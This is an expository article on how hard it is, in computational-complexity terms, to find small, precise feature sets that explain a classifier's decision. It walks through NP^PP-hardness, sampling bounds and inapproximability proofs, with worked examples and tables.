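# How hard it is to find small, precise feature sets for a classifier's decision when approximate answers are allowed

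## What is a small precise feature set, and what counts as an approximate one?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into good and bad risks or photographs into breeds of dog. One way to explain a single decision is to name a few features of the input that settle it, more or less regardless of everything else. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) applies this approach to a model built from 400 decision trees and trained on records from the Lending Club website. For one application that the model classed as a bad loan, the explanation was a single condition, a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For a photograph that a neural network labelled "beagle", the explanation was a handful of patches showing parts of the dog. The researchers kept those patches, laid other pictures over the rest, and found composites that the network still confidently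 labelled "beagle" although the animal was under water or had a human body.

A feature set that explains a classifier's decision should be small enough for a person to understand and precise, meaning that the named features determine the decision. Finding the smallest set that is precise enough is computationally hard. Few people need the exact optimum, though, so it is more useful to ask whether a reasonable approximation is any easier to find.

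### Precision and δ-relevant sets

The theory mostly strips the classifier down to a function f that takes d binary features and returns 0 or 1. A condition like "FICO score at most 649" becomes one feature, with value 1 if it holds. Let x be the input whose decision needs explaining and S a subset of the d features. Keep the features in S at the values they have in x, flip a fair coin for each of the others, and call the resulting random input y. The precision of S is

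P( f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S ),

which is the share of all possible completions on which the classifier repeats its decision. (Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the free features from a dataset or from other images. Coin flips, that is, the uniform distribution, are the usual choice in the proofs.)

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) calls a set with precision at least δ a "δ-relevant set". *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls it a "δ-sufficient reason", and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls it a "probabilistic abductive explanation". If the precision is exactly 1, so that no completion changes the decision, the set is a sufficient reason, which complexity theorists call a "certificate" and logicians call an "implicant".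 A δ-relevant set is irreducible if none of its proper subsets is δ-relevant. A smallest δ-relevant set is always irreducible, but an irreducible set can be much larger than the smallest one.

Allowing δ below 1 can make the feature set much smaller. Take an input of twenty 1s and a classifier that returns 0 only when exactly one feature is 0. If any feature is left free, setting it to 0 while the others stay at 1 changes the decision, so the only sufficient reason consists of all twenty features. Yet the classifier returns 0 on just 20 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, so even the empty set has precision above 0.9999. Wäldchen and colleagues describe the same problem in image classification. An adversary can often change a prediction by altering a small region of the picture, so a sufficient reason has to cover much of the image, even when the object in it is small.

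Their own illustration is an 8-bit string. The classifier returns 1 if the string contains three zeros in a row, and the input is 01000010. Fix positions 3, 4 and 5 and the run is there whatever happens elsewhere, so the precision is 1. Positions 4, 5 and 6 do equally well, which means that the smallest sufficient reason need not be unique. Now keep only positions 4 and 5. A zero at position 3 or at position 6 completes the run, and if both come up 1 there is no room for a run anywhere, so the precision is 3/4. Positions 3 and 4 do slightly better. A zero at position 2 or 5 completes the run, again with probability 3/4, and in the remaining quarter of cases positions 6 to 8 may still all be zero, with probability 1/8. That gives 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/8 = 25/32. Counting completions in the same way for a few other sets yields:

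| Positions fixed | Completions with decision 1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 107 of 256 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 40 of 128 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 70 of 128 | 0.55 |
| 2 and 4 | 28 of 64 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 8 | 33 of 64 | 0.52 |
| 4 and 5 | 48 of 64 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 50 of 64 | 0.78 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 32 of 32 | 1 |

Fixing more features can lower the precision. Fixing position 4 alone gives a precision of 0.55, but also fixing position 2 lowers it to 0.44, because position 2 holds a 1, which makes a run less likely. Wäldchen and colleagues compare this to a photograph of a cat and a dog that a classifier labels "cat". Fixing more of the dog makes that label less certain. This failure of monotonicity causes much of the difficulty described in later sections.

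### Where the question came from

The version with perfect precision is old. Irreducible sufficient reasons are the prime implicants of logic, and Valiant was looking for efficient ways to find certificates in 1984, as Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) recount in *Certification with an NP oracle*. Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed prime implicants as explanations of classifier decisions in 2018. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) developed a theory of sufficient reasons for Boolean classifiers in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, using college admission as their main example.

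The idea of accepting precision below 1 came from practical work. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, defines precision and aims to find the shortest rule whose precision stays above a threshold, but notes that solving this exactly is infeasible. Anchors (2018) uses a threshold of 0.95 in its examples. Among rules that pass the threshold, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the largest coverage, which is the probability that the rule applies to a random input. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that under the uniform distribution a set S has coverage 2^(−|S|), so maximizing coverage means choosing the smallest set. Anchors searches heuristically and gives no guarantee on the size of the set it finds.

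The difficulty of the underlying problem was an open question until Wäldchen and colleagues studied it in a 2019 preprint, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, and then in the 2021 journal paper. Bassan and colleagues credit them with the first complexity analysis of probabilistic sufficient reasons.

### Four ways to settle for less

The most obvious way to relax the problem is to allow a larger set. An algorithm has approximation factor c if the set it returns is never more than c times as large as the smallest possible one. In the string example with δ = 1/2, position 4 alone is enough, so returning positions 1 and 8 is off by a factor of 2. Returning all d features always achieves precision 1 and is off by at most a factor of d, which Wäldchen, in *Interactive Classification 5*, calls the trivial approximation. A guarantee is therefore useful only if its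 factor is well below d.

An algorithm may also be allowed to fall short of the requested precision. With a precision gap γ, it may return a set of precision δ − γ, while the benchmark remains the smallest set of precision δ. In the string example with δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.05, no two positions reach 0.8, so the benchmark is three features. But positions 4 and 5 have precision 0.75, so the algorithm may return them, even though they form a smaller set than the benchmark. Wäldchen and colleagues accept any size k such that some set of size k has precision at least δ − γ and no set smaller than k has precision δ. This leniency is sensible because a user of an explanation is unlikely to care whether its precision is 0.8 or 0.7999999.

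One can also ignore how the set's size compares with others and ask only that it be irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of it is sufficient. An irreducible set can still be much larger than the smallest sufficient one. Suppose a classifier with d features returns 1 if feature 1 is on or if all the other features are on, and the input is all 1s. Feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason. The other d − 1 features together are also a sufficient reason, and they form an irreducible set because all of them are needed. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) warn that irreducible sets for a single classifier can range in size from 1 to d − 1.

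When δ is below 1, it is not obvious how to recognise an irreducible set, because it may be possible to remove several features together but not any one alone. The earlier classifier, which returns 0 only when exactly one feature is 0, gives an example with three features, the input 111 and δ = 0.6. All three features together have precision 1, any two have precision 1/2, and the empty set has precision 5/8. Removing one feature from the full set therefore takes the precision below 0.6, but removing all three does not. Izza and colleagues distinguish "locally-minimal" sets, from which no single feature can be removed, from "subset-minimal" ones, which are the irreducible sets. At δ = 1 the distinction disappears, because adding features to a sufficient reason always gives another sufficient reason.

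The remaining concession is a weaker guarantee, which compares the answer with what other inputs need instead of with the best set for the same input. The certificate complexity of an input is the size of its smallest sufficient reason. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, measure the classifier by the maximum over all inputs, whereas Blanc, Lange and Tan use the average. For the three-zeros classifier these numbers are close together. The input 01000010 needs 3 features. The worst of the 256 strings, 10011001, needs 4, because only all four of its 1s together rule out a run. The 64 strings with 1s at positions 3 and 6 need 2, the other 191 need 3, and the average is about 2.75.

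The two figures can also be very far apart. With the "feature 1 or all the others" classifier, the all-ones input needs only one feature, but turning feature 1 off gives an input that needs d − 1. An algorithm guaranteed only to stay within the worst-input figure could therefore return d − 1 features for the all-ones input, where one is enough.

Published results often combine several of these concessions, so two theorems about "approximating" the smallest set may have very little in common. Blanc, Lange and Tan, for example, use the average yardstick, allow precision below 1, and guarantee success only on most inputs.

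### How to read a hardness claim

Hardness claims are about how running time grows with the length of the problem's description. Here the description is the input x and the classifier, typically written as a Boolean circuit, which is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. It does not include a table of all 2^d decisions, which would be too long to write down for even a hundred features.

P is the class of yes/no questions that some algorithm can answer in time polynomial in the length of the question's description. NP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In the standard example, satisfiability (SAT), the question is whether some setting of the variables makes a given logical formula true, and any such setting is a proof. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

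A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time translation of each instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. If SAT reduces to a problem, that problem is NP-hard, and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for SAT and every other problem in NP.

This alone rules out only exact solutions. To rule out approximate ones, complexity theorists use gap problems, in which the "yes" and "no" cases lie far apart and any answer is fine for the cases in between. In the version of Wäldchen and colleagues, the answer is "yes" if some set of at most k features has precision at least δ, and "no" if every set of at most m features, with m much larger than k, has precision below δ − γ. Suppose k is 10, m is 1,000, and a fast algorithm has approximation factor 50. It returns at most 500 features in a "yes" case and more than 1,000 in a "no" case, where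 no smaller set reaches even precision δ − γ, so the size of its output is enough to tell the cases apart. If the gap problem is NP-hard, the algorithm could therefore be used to solve SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. A reduction that produces a wider gap between k and m rules out a larger approximation factor.

Part of the problem lies beyond NP, because even computing the precision of one given set means counting completions. PP is the class for majority counting, such as deciding whether more than half of a formula's 2^d assignments satisfy it, even if the margin is a single assignment. BPP is the class of questions that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3, and repeating the run can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. Estimating a precision by sampling falls within BPP, and it works as long as the true value is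 not too close to the threshold.

An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from a given class in one step, and a superscript names that class. The exact search for δ below 1 is complete for NP^PP, which is NP with a PP oracle. NP^NP is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes above NP, and it covers questions of the form "is there a choice such that every response to it fails?" The search for a small sufficient reason has this form because it guesses a set, then uses an NP oracle to check whether any completion changes the decision. The level matters in practice because SAT solvers are good enough to stand in for an NP oracle on many real problems. Blanc and colleagues point out in their paper on NP oracles that an NP^NP-hard problem stays intractable even if every call to the solver takes a single step.

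## Why is the exact search hard, and what does sampling remove?

Suppose a classifier has 100 binary features and someone wants the smallest δ-relevant set for one of its decisions. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten of the features, and the precision of each set is an average over 2^90 completions. Brute force therefore fails both at choosing a set and at computing its precision. Sampling can estimate the precision of a given set if a small error is acceptable, but it does very little to help choose the set.

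Either job can be hard while the other is easy. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measured them separately for three kinds of classifier. One kind is the decision tree, which tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf with the decision. Computing a precision is easy here. A leaf that lies behind three tests of free features receives 1/8 of the completions, so it is enough to add up the shares of the leaves with the right decision. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is nevertheless NP-complete. (Strictly, Barceló and colleagues state this for free binary decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees in which branches may merge again.)

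For linear classifiers, counting is the hard part instead. A linear classifier adds up the weights of the features that are on and returns 1 if the total reaches a threshold. One can find the smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time by ranking the features by how strongly they push towards the decision and taking them from the top until they guarantee it. But counting completions is #P-complete, where #P is the class of counting problems such as "how many assignments satisfy this formula?".

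Both problems are hard for neural networks. For networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, counting is #P-complete and finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP^NP-complete.

### The exact problem is NP^PP-complete

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for Boolean circuits and any fixed precision threshold δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether an input has a δ-relevant set of at most k features is NP^PP-complete. Each value of δ defines a separate problem, but all of these problems are equally hard, so lowering the required precision from 0.99 to 0.6 does not help in the worst case.

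A completeness proof needs an upper bound and a lower bound. For the upper bound, an NP machine handles the choice by guessing a set of at most k features, and a PP oracle handles the counting by checking whether the set's precision reaches δ. The theorem excludes a precision of 1, where an NP oracle is enough for the check.

The lower bound follows by reduction from E-MAJ-SAT, which Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk introduced in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* as a basic NP^PP-complete problem. Its input is a logical formula and a number k. The problem is to decide whether the first k variables can be set so that more than half of the settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. The first k variables are like a plan, and the others are like chance events.

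E-MAJ-SAT resembles the search for a precise feature set but differs from it in three ways. In E-MAJ-SAT one chooses the values of variables, whereas in an explanation each feature is either fixed at its input value or randomized. Only certain variables may be set in E-MAJ-SAT, whereas an explanation may use any features. The threshold in E-MAJ-SAT is also one half instead of δ. Wäldchen and colleagues remove these differences one at a time.

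### From E-MAJ-SAT to feature sets

The reduction gives every choice variable u a twin v, so that choosing which features to fix can encode a choice of 0 or 1 for each variable. In the input to be explained, u is 0 and v is 1, so fixing u stands for choosing 0 and fixing v stands for choosing 1. The new classifier has one extra feature, t, which acts as a coin. The classifier evaluates the formula as before, but flips the result if any pair of twins disagrees and t is 1. When any twins disagree, the output is 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so only completions in which all twins agree can move the overall probability of a 1 above or below 1/2.

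Take the formula (u OR r1) AND (u OR r2) with u as the only choice variable. With u = 1 the formula is always true, and with u = 0 it is true for one of the four settings of r1 and r2, so the E-MAJ-SAT answer is "yes". The new classifier gives these probabilities:

| Features fixed | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|
| v, at 1 | 3/4 |
| u, at 0 | 3/8 |
| neither | 9/16 |
| both | 1/2 |

If v is fixed at 1, then half the time u is also 1 and the formula is true. The other half of the time the twins disagree and the result depends on the coin, so the formula is true with probability 3/4. Fixing both twins forces them to disagree, so the probability is exactly 1/2. Fixing neither gives the average of the probabilities from fixing each twin alone, so if that average exceeds 1/2, at least one of those two probabilities does too. Any set with a probability above 1/2 can therefore be turned into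 one that fixes exactly one twin of each pair, and such a set gives a solution to the E-MAJ-SAT problem.

The margin becomes very small as the number of pairs, k, grows. If the chosen setting makes the formula true with probability p, the new classifier returns 1 with probability 1/2 + (p − 1/2)/2^k. For k = 20 and p = 1, this is about 0.5000005. The reduction is still valid, because PP can detect a majority that holds by a single completion, but no user of an explanation would care about so small a difference.

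So far, a set can contain only twins. The next step has to allow any features while ensuring that including the wrong ones doesn't help. Each selectable feature therefore gets a guard, a new feature whose value in the input is 1. The classifier now returns 1 only if the earlier conditions hold and every selectable feature either has its original value or has a guard equal to 1. If a set fixes neither a feature nor its guard, that pair fails the new condition with probability 1/4. With three such pairs, all the conditions hold with probability at most (3/4)^3 = 27/64, which is below 1/2. So if a set makes the classifier return 1 with probability above 1/2, it can leave at most two pairs entirely unfixed.

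The size limit equals the number of pairs, so a set that misses at most two pairs can include at most two features elsewhere. The construction makes these two features useless by replacing each feature that should stay random with three copies and using only their parity (whether the number of 1s among them is odd). Fixing two copies leaves the third random, so the parity is still a fair coin flip. Conversely, every intended choice fits the limit exactly, because it can be made by fixing one feature from each pair, either the feature itself or the guard.

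The last step is to move the threshold from 1/2 to δ. For example, if δ is 0.9, we can combine the classifier by OR with an independent circuit that returns 1 with probability q, which turns a probability p into p + (1 − p)q. E-MAJ-SAT requires a probability strictly above 1/2, so q must turn 1/2 into a value below 0.9 and the next possible probability into at least 0.9. The first condition means q must be below 0.8, since q = 0.8 would turn 1/2 into exactly 0.9. With ten features, the next possible probability is 1/2 + 1/1024, so q must also be at least about 0.7996.

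Wäldchen and colleagues build such a piece from groups of new features. It returns 1 if every feature in at least one group is 1. Groups of 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 features, 22 in all, raise the probability to 0.5, then 0.75, 0.781, 0.795, 0.798 and 0.7997, which is inside the window. The window shrinks exponentially with the number d of original features, but each new group at least halves the remaining error, so a number of features proportional to d² is enough. For δ below 1/2, replacing the OR with an AND lowers the threshold in the same way.

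So far the construction controls the probability that the classifier outputs 1, but precision is the probability that the classifier repeats the decision it made on the input. The two are equal only if the classifier returns 1 on the input. To ensure this, the construction adds many new features, all 1 in the input, and makes the classifier return 1 whenever all of them are 1. A random completion almost never makes them all 1, even if a set fixes as many of them as its size limit allows. A final adjustment keeps this tiny extra probability from pushing any set over the threshold.

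Every step enlarges the classifier only polynomially, so a fast algorithm for finding smallest δ-relevant sets would give fast algorithms for E-MAJ-SAT and every other problem in NP^PP. The result also covers neural networks, since ReLU networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 can emulate Boolean circuits of similar width and depth. Bassan and colleagues extend the hardness result to tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

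### Estimating a precision by sampling

The thin margins in this proof suggest relaxing the precision threshold, because sampling cannot settle cases this close to it. With a precision gap γ, a set with precision at least δ should pass, a set with precision below δ − γ should fail, and either answer is acceptable for a set in between.

The test of Wäldchen and colleagues draws n random completions, runs the classifier on each, and lets the set pass if the observed share of repeated decisions is at least δ − γ/2, halfway through the gap. For the test to go wrong, the observed share has to differ from the true precision by at least γ/2 in one particular direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random quantities, limits the probability that an average of n values between 0 and 1 misses its expectation by t or more in a given direction to at most

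exp(−2nt²).

With t = γ/2 this becomes exp(−nγ²/2). Requiring an error probability of at most 1/3 and solving for n gives n ≥ 2 ln(3)/γ². For γ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 219.7, so 220 samples are enough. For a general error probability η the formula is 2 ln(1/η)/γ², and the sample counts come out as follows:

| Precision gap γ | Samples for error at most 1/3 | Samples for error at most 0.001 |
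|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 220 | 1,382 |
| 0.05 | 879 | 5,527 |
| 0.01 | 21,973 | 138,156 |

Greater certainty requires few extra samples, because the formula depends only on the logarithm of the error probability. Halving the gap γ, however, quadruples the number of samples. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so 220 samples are enough for a classifier with twenty features or a million, although each run of the larger classifier takes longer.

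In the earlier example of 8-bit strings with three zeros in a row, if δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.05, a set passes the test when its observed share is at least 0.775. Positions 3, 4 and 5 have precision 1 and always pass. Positions 1 and 8 have precision 0.52 and almost always fail. Positions 3 and 4 have precision 0.78, which is inside the gap, so they may pass on one run and fail on the next.

A user may also want an estimate of the precision rather than a pass or fail. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for errors in both directions. By its formula, 1,521 samples put the estimate within 0.05 of the true precision with probability at least 0.999, slightly more than the 1,382 needed for the pass-or-fail test with γ = 0.1.

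Sampling would not make the exact problem tractable. In the E-MAJ-SAT example with k = 20, the difference between success and failure could be as small as one part in two million, even when the formula is always true under the chosen setting. Detecting a difference that small with this test would take nearly ten trillion samples, and each additional choice variable quadruples that number.

### What the gap leaves untouched

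Wäldchen and colleagues show that the gap problem introduced earlier lies in NP^BPP when its size limits k and m are equal. An NP machine guesses a set, and the sampling test, which runs in randomized polynomial time, replaces the PP oracle. Sets inside the gap cannot cause a wrong answer, because a "no" case has none and accepting one in a "yes" case still gives the right answer.

This is a large drop in complexity. Many complexity theorists expect BPP to equal P, in which case NP^BPP would equal NP and the gapped problem would be no harder than SAT. In the exact problem, every check requires solving a full counting problem.

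Sampling still leaves the guess in place. An NP machine is a mathematical device that finds a good set by guessing whenever one exists, but a real computer has to find it another way. Suppose it tests every set of ten features out of 100 with γ = 0.1. An error probability of 1/3 per set is far too high, since millions of bad sets could pass by chance. To keep the probability of any error below 0.001, each of the 17 trillion sets needs about 7,500 samples. That is a modest number for one set, but at a million runs of the classifier per second, the whole search would take about 4,000 years.

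The estimates do not always guide the search well enough to let it skip most of the sets. Suppose the decision depends only on whether an odd number of ten particular features are on, and the other 90 features are irrelevant. Any set that omits even one of the ten has precision exactly 1/2, so a set with nine of them scores no higher than a set with none. A search that uses only precision therefore has nothing to guide it until it tries a set containing all ten. There is an easier way to find the ten features of this particular classifier, because flipping a single feature of the input changes the decision exactly when that feature is one of the ten. No such shortcut exists for arbitrary circuits unless P = NP. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the gapped problem remains NP-hard, and that even the size of the smallest set is hard to approximate.

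Finding a smallest set is hard even for decision trees, where no sampling is needed. Subercaseaux and colleagues observe that a tree's precisions are easy to compute exactly, but that even someone who knows the smallest set has k features has no obvious way to find it that is better than trying all sets of that size. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest δ-relevant set for decision trees, for any fixed δ above 0 and up to 1. The gap doesn't help here because it simplifies computing precisions, which is already easy for trees.

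The gap helps much more for linear classifiers, since their difficulty comes from counting alone. Subercaseaux and colleagues show this with the knapsack counting problem, which asks how many subsets of a list of n whole numbers have a sum of at most T. They use the numbers as weights, set the threshold to T + 1, and let the input be all 1s. The completions with decision 1 then correspond to the subsets whose sum exceeds T. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with T = 3, five of the eight subsets have a sum of at most 3, so the empty feature set has precision 3/8. In general, if N subsets have a sum of at most T, the empty feature set has precision 1 − N/2^n.

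The smallest δ-relevant set has size 0 exactly when the empty set is precise enough. With δ = 1 − m/2^n, this happens exactly when N, the number of completions that change the decision, is at most m. Finding the smallest size for a few different values of m therefore determines N. A polynomial-time algorithm for the exact size would thus solve a #P-complete counting problem, and FP, the class of functions computable in polynomial time, would equal #P. This argument requires δ to be part of the input and precise enough to distinguish counts that differ by one completion. Allowing a gap removes that precision, and sampling and a ranking of the features are then enough to find small sets for linear classifiers efficiently.

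### Exact results by type of classifier

The table lists the known results for finding the smallest set without approximation, under the uniform distribution. The result for circuits at precision 1 comes from 1995 work by Eiter and Gottlob, which Wäldchen and colleagues cite.

| Classifier | Precision exactly 1 | Precision δ below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean circuits | NP^NP-hard (Wäldchen and colleagues) | NP^PP-complete for every fixed δ (Wäldchen and colleagues) |
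| ReLU neural networks | NP^NP-complete (Barceló and colleagues) | NP^PP-hard (Wäldchen and colleagues; Bassan and colleagues) |
| Decision trees | NP-complete (Barceló and colleagues) | in NP, but not solvable in polynomial time for any fixed δ unless P = NP (Arenas and colleagues) |
| Linear classifiers | solvable in polynomial time (Barceló and colleagues) | not solvable in polynomial time unless FP = #P, with δ part of the question (Subercaseaux and colleagues) |

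## Does accepting a much larger or less precise set make the search easy?

Sampling handles the counting in the search for a small precise set, but the features must still be chosen. Many problems where the choice is hard become easy if a larger answer is acceptable. For example, finding the smallest group of junctions that touches every road on a map is NP-hard, but a simple method finds a group at most twice as large. It repeatedly picks a road with neither end chosen and adds both ends to the group, until every road is touched.

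Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the search for a feature set stays hard even if the set may be both vastly larger than necessary and far less precise than requested.

### What the theorem rules out

By the theorem, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for the gapped problem has an approximation factor of d^(1−α), where d is the number of features and α is any number strictly between 0 and 1. This holds for every precision threshold δ strictly between 0 and 1 and every precision gap γ with 0 ≤ γ < δ.

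The algorithm in this statement only has to return a size, not a set. Because the gap can make several sizes correct, an algorithm has factor c if its output is at least k and at most ck for some correct size k.

The theorem covers every gap γ from 0 up to, but not including, δ. At γ = δ, every set passes, including the empty one. A correct answer for a small gap is also correct for a larger one, so the claim is strongest when γ is close to δ. With δ = 0.99 and γ = 0.98, the algorithm may return a set with precision 0.01, which means that the decision changes in up to 99% of completions, and the search is still hard. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), a companion paper, states the theorem for γ = 0, where the set must reach the full threshold.

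The excluded factors come very close to the trivial factor d. For a classifier with a million features they are:

| α | Excluded factor d^(1−α) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 251,189 |
| 0.01 | 870,964 |

A factor of 251,189 is an extremely weak guarantee. If the smallest precise set has four features, the guarantee allows about a million, so an algorithm can return every feature. It has to return a smaller set only when three or fewer features would suffice. For any one value of d this may be easy, since a computer could in principle try all sets of three features. But the cutoff, d^0.1, grows with d, and the theorem shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can meet the guarantee for all d.

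The theorem still allows a factor that is smaller than d by less than any fixed power of d. A randomized algorithm can achieve a factor of d/10, for example, if γ is above 0. It tests every set of up to nine features by sampling and returns the smallest size that passes. If none passes, the smallest δ-relevant set almost certainly has at least ten features, so returning all d is off by a factor of at most d/10. The number of tests grows like d^9, which is polynomial but far too large in practice. The theorem doesn't exclude a factor of d/log d either, because for large d this exceeds d^(1−α) for any fixed α. Neither factor is much use to someone who wants a short explanation. Wäldchen concludes that no procedure can be proven to systematically find small, precise features where they exist.

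Few natural problems are this hard to approximate. A well-known one is maximum clique, which asks for the largest group of points in a network that are all directly connected to each other. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) cites a 1999 result by Håstad that rules out the same kind of approximation factor for this problem. Håstad's proof needed some of the most advanced techniques in complexity theory, while the proof for feature sets takes about two pages.

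### Turning a formula into a classifier

The proof is a reduction from SAT. It takes a formula with n variables, written as an AND of clauses, each an OR of variables or their negations, and builds a classifier and an input to explain. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the input has a small and very precise feature set. If no assignment does, every set with even modest precision is huge.

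As in the NP^PP proof, the new proof has to turn the choice between 0 and 1 for a variable into a choice between fixing features and leaving them random. The twins used in the NP^PP proof gave margins smaller than any reasonable precision gap, so the new proof needs an encoding that produces probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The construction replaces each variable in the formula with the AND of a block of q new features, all of which are 1 in the input being explained. Fixing a whole block therefore sets its variable to 1. If the block is left free, the variable is 1 only if all q coin flips come up 1, which has probability 2^(−q), so it is almost always 0 (in 1,023 out of 1,024 completions when q = 10). Any assignment can therefore be expressed as a feature set by fixing the blocks of the variables that should be 1 and leaving the others free.

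The second ingredient is a long AND of separate features, which the construction joins to the formula by OR. These padding features are also all 1 in the input. The finished classifier returns 1 if

(the formula is true for the block values) OR (all padding features are 1).

As in the NP^PP proof, the padding makes the classifier return 1 on the input, so precision is the probability of a 1. It also ensures that when the formula is unsatisfiable, the classifier can return 1 in only one way, which requires fixing almost all of the padding features. Without the padding, an unsatisfiable formula would produce a classifier that always returns 0, so the empty set would have precision 1, the opposite of what the proof needs.

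In the notation of the gap problem, k is the size that is enough in a "yes" case and m is the size that is still too small in a "no" case. Wäldchen and colleagues choose the numbers as follows, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down:

- q = ⌈log₂(n/(1 − δ))⌉, the number of features in each block
- p = ⌊log₂(1/(δ − γ))⌋ + 1, a small reserve of padding features
- k = nq, the number of features in all blocks together
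- m = ⌈max(2k(k^(1−α) + p^(1−α)), (2k)^(1/α) + 1)⌉, the length of the padding without the reserve

The padding has m + p features in total, so the classifier has d = k + m + p.

Suppose first that the formula is satisfiable. Fixing the blocks of the variables that a satisfying assignment sets to 1 uses at most k features. The only possible failure is that a free block comes up all 1s by chance. There are at most n free blocks, and each fails with probability 2^(−q), so the probability of any failure is at most n · 2^(−q). The choice of q makes this at most 1 − δ, so the set has precision at least δ.

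Now suppose the formula is unsatisfiable. No block values make it true, so the classifier returns 1 only if every padding feature is 1. A set of at most m features leaves at least p of the m + p padding features free, so its precision is at most 2^(−p), which is less than δ − γ by the choice of p.

### An example with 918 features

Take the formula

(x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR NOT x2) AND (x1 OR x3)

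with δ = 0.9, γ = 0.4 and α = 1/2. It has three variables, so q = ⌈log₂ 30⌉ = 5 and k = 15. The algorithm may accept precision 0.5, so p = ⌊log₂ 2⌋ + 1 = 2. The first term in the maximum for m is about 159 and the second is 30² + 1 = 901, so m = 901. The classifier has 15 + 901 + 2 = 918 features, of which 903 are padding.

Setting x1 to 1 and the other two variables to 0 satisfies the formula. The matching feature set consists of the five copies of x1. With these fixed, the formula fails only if all five copies of x2 happen to come up 1, which has probability 1/32. The precision is therefore 31/32, or about 0.97. Other sets give very different values:

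| Features fixed | Number fixed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.03 |
| copies of x1 | 5 | 0.97 |
| copies of x2 | 5 | 0.03 |
| copies of x3 | 5 | 0.06 |
| copies of x1 and x2 | 10 | 2^(−903), practically 0 |
| copies of x2 and x3 | 10 | 0.97 |
| copies of x1, x2 and x3 | 15 | 2^(−903), practically 0 |
| all padding features | 903 | 1 |

A polynomial-time algorithm with factor d^(1/2) would have a factor of √918, or about 30.3. For a satisfiable formula with three variables, at most 15 features are enough, so the algorithm returns at most 15 × 30.3, which rounds down to 454. (For this particular formula it returns at most 151, since the smallest set has five features. Four copies of x1 reach a precision of only 0.48.)

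Adding the clauses (NOT x1 OR x2) and (NOT x2 OR NOT x3) makes the formula unsatisfiable. If x1 is 1, one clause now requires x2 to be 1 and another requires it to be 0. If x1 is 0, x2 and x3 must both be 1, which violates the last clause. The values of q, p, k and m don't change, because they depend on the number of variables and not on the clauses. But now only the padding can produce a 1. Leaving one padding feature free gives a precision of 1/2, and leaving two free gives 1/4. A precision of 0.5 therefore requires at least 902 features, so the algorithm must return more than 901.

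So an output of 454 or less means the formula is satisfiable, and an output of 902 or more means it is not. The construction works the same way for thousands of variables as for these three, so a polynomial-time algorithm with this approximation factor would solve SAT in polynomial time.

### How much padding the proof needs

The algorithm's output can tell the two cases apart only if the largest possible output for a satisfiable formula, k · d^(1−α), is below m. Because d includes the padding, a longer padding raises both m and the factor that the algorithm is allowed, d^(1−α). This factor grows more slowly than d, so m exceeds k · d^(1−α) once the padding is long enough.

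The formula for m makes it long enough. A power between 0 and 1 of a sum is at most the sum of the powers, so

k · d^(1−α) ≤ k · m^(1−α) + k · (k^(1−α) + p^(1−α)).

The first term on the right equals m · k/m^α. Since m is larger than (2k)^(1/α), m^α is larger than 2k, so the first term is less than m/2. The second term is at most m/2 because m is at least 2k(k^(1−α) + p^(1−α)). The sum of the two terms is therefore less than m.

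The same formulas show what each concession to the algorithm costs the proof:

| Variables n | δ | γ | α | Features d | Factor | Output if satisfiable | Output if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 918 | 30.3 | at most 454 | more than 901 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1/2 | 2,951 | 54.3 | at most 1,466 | more than 2,917 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 810,018 | 27,000 | at most 405,006 | more than 810,001 |
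| 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 4,001,003 | 2,000 | at most 2,000,250 | more than 4,000,001 |

The proof needs very few extra features to handle lower precision. Accepting sets with precision 0.01 instead of 0.5 raises the reserve p from two features to seven. (Most of the extra features in the second row come from the higher δ, which requires longer blocks.) This is why the gap makes almost no difference here, although it made a large difference to checking a single set.

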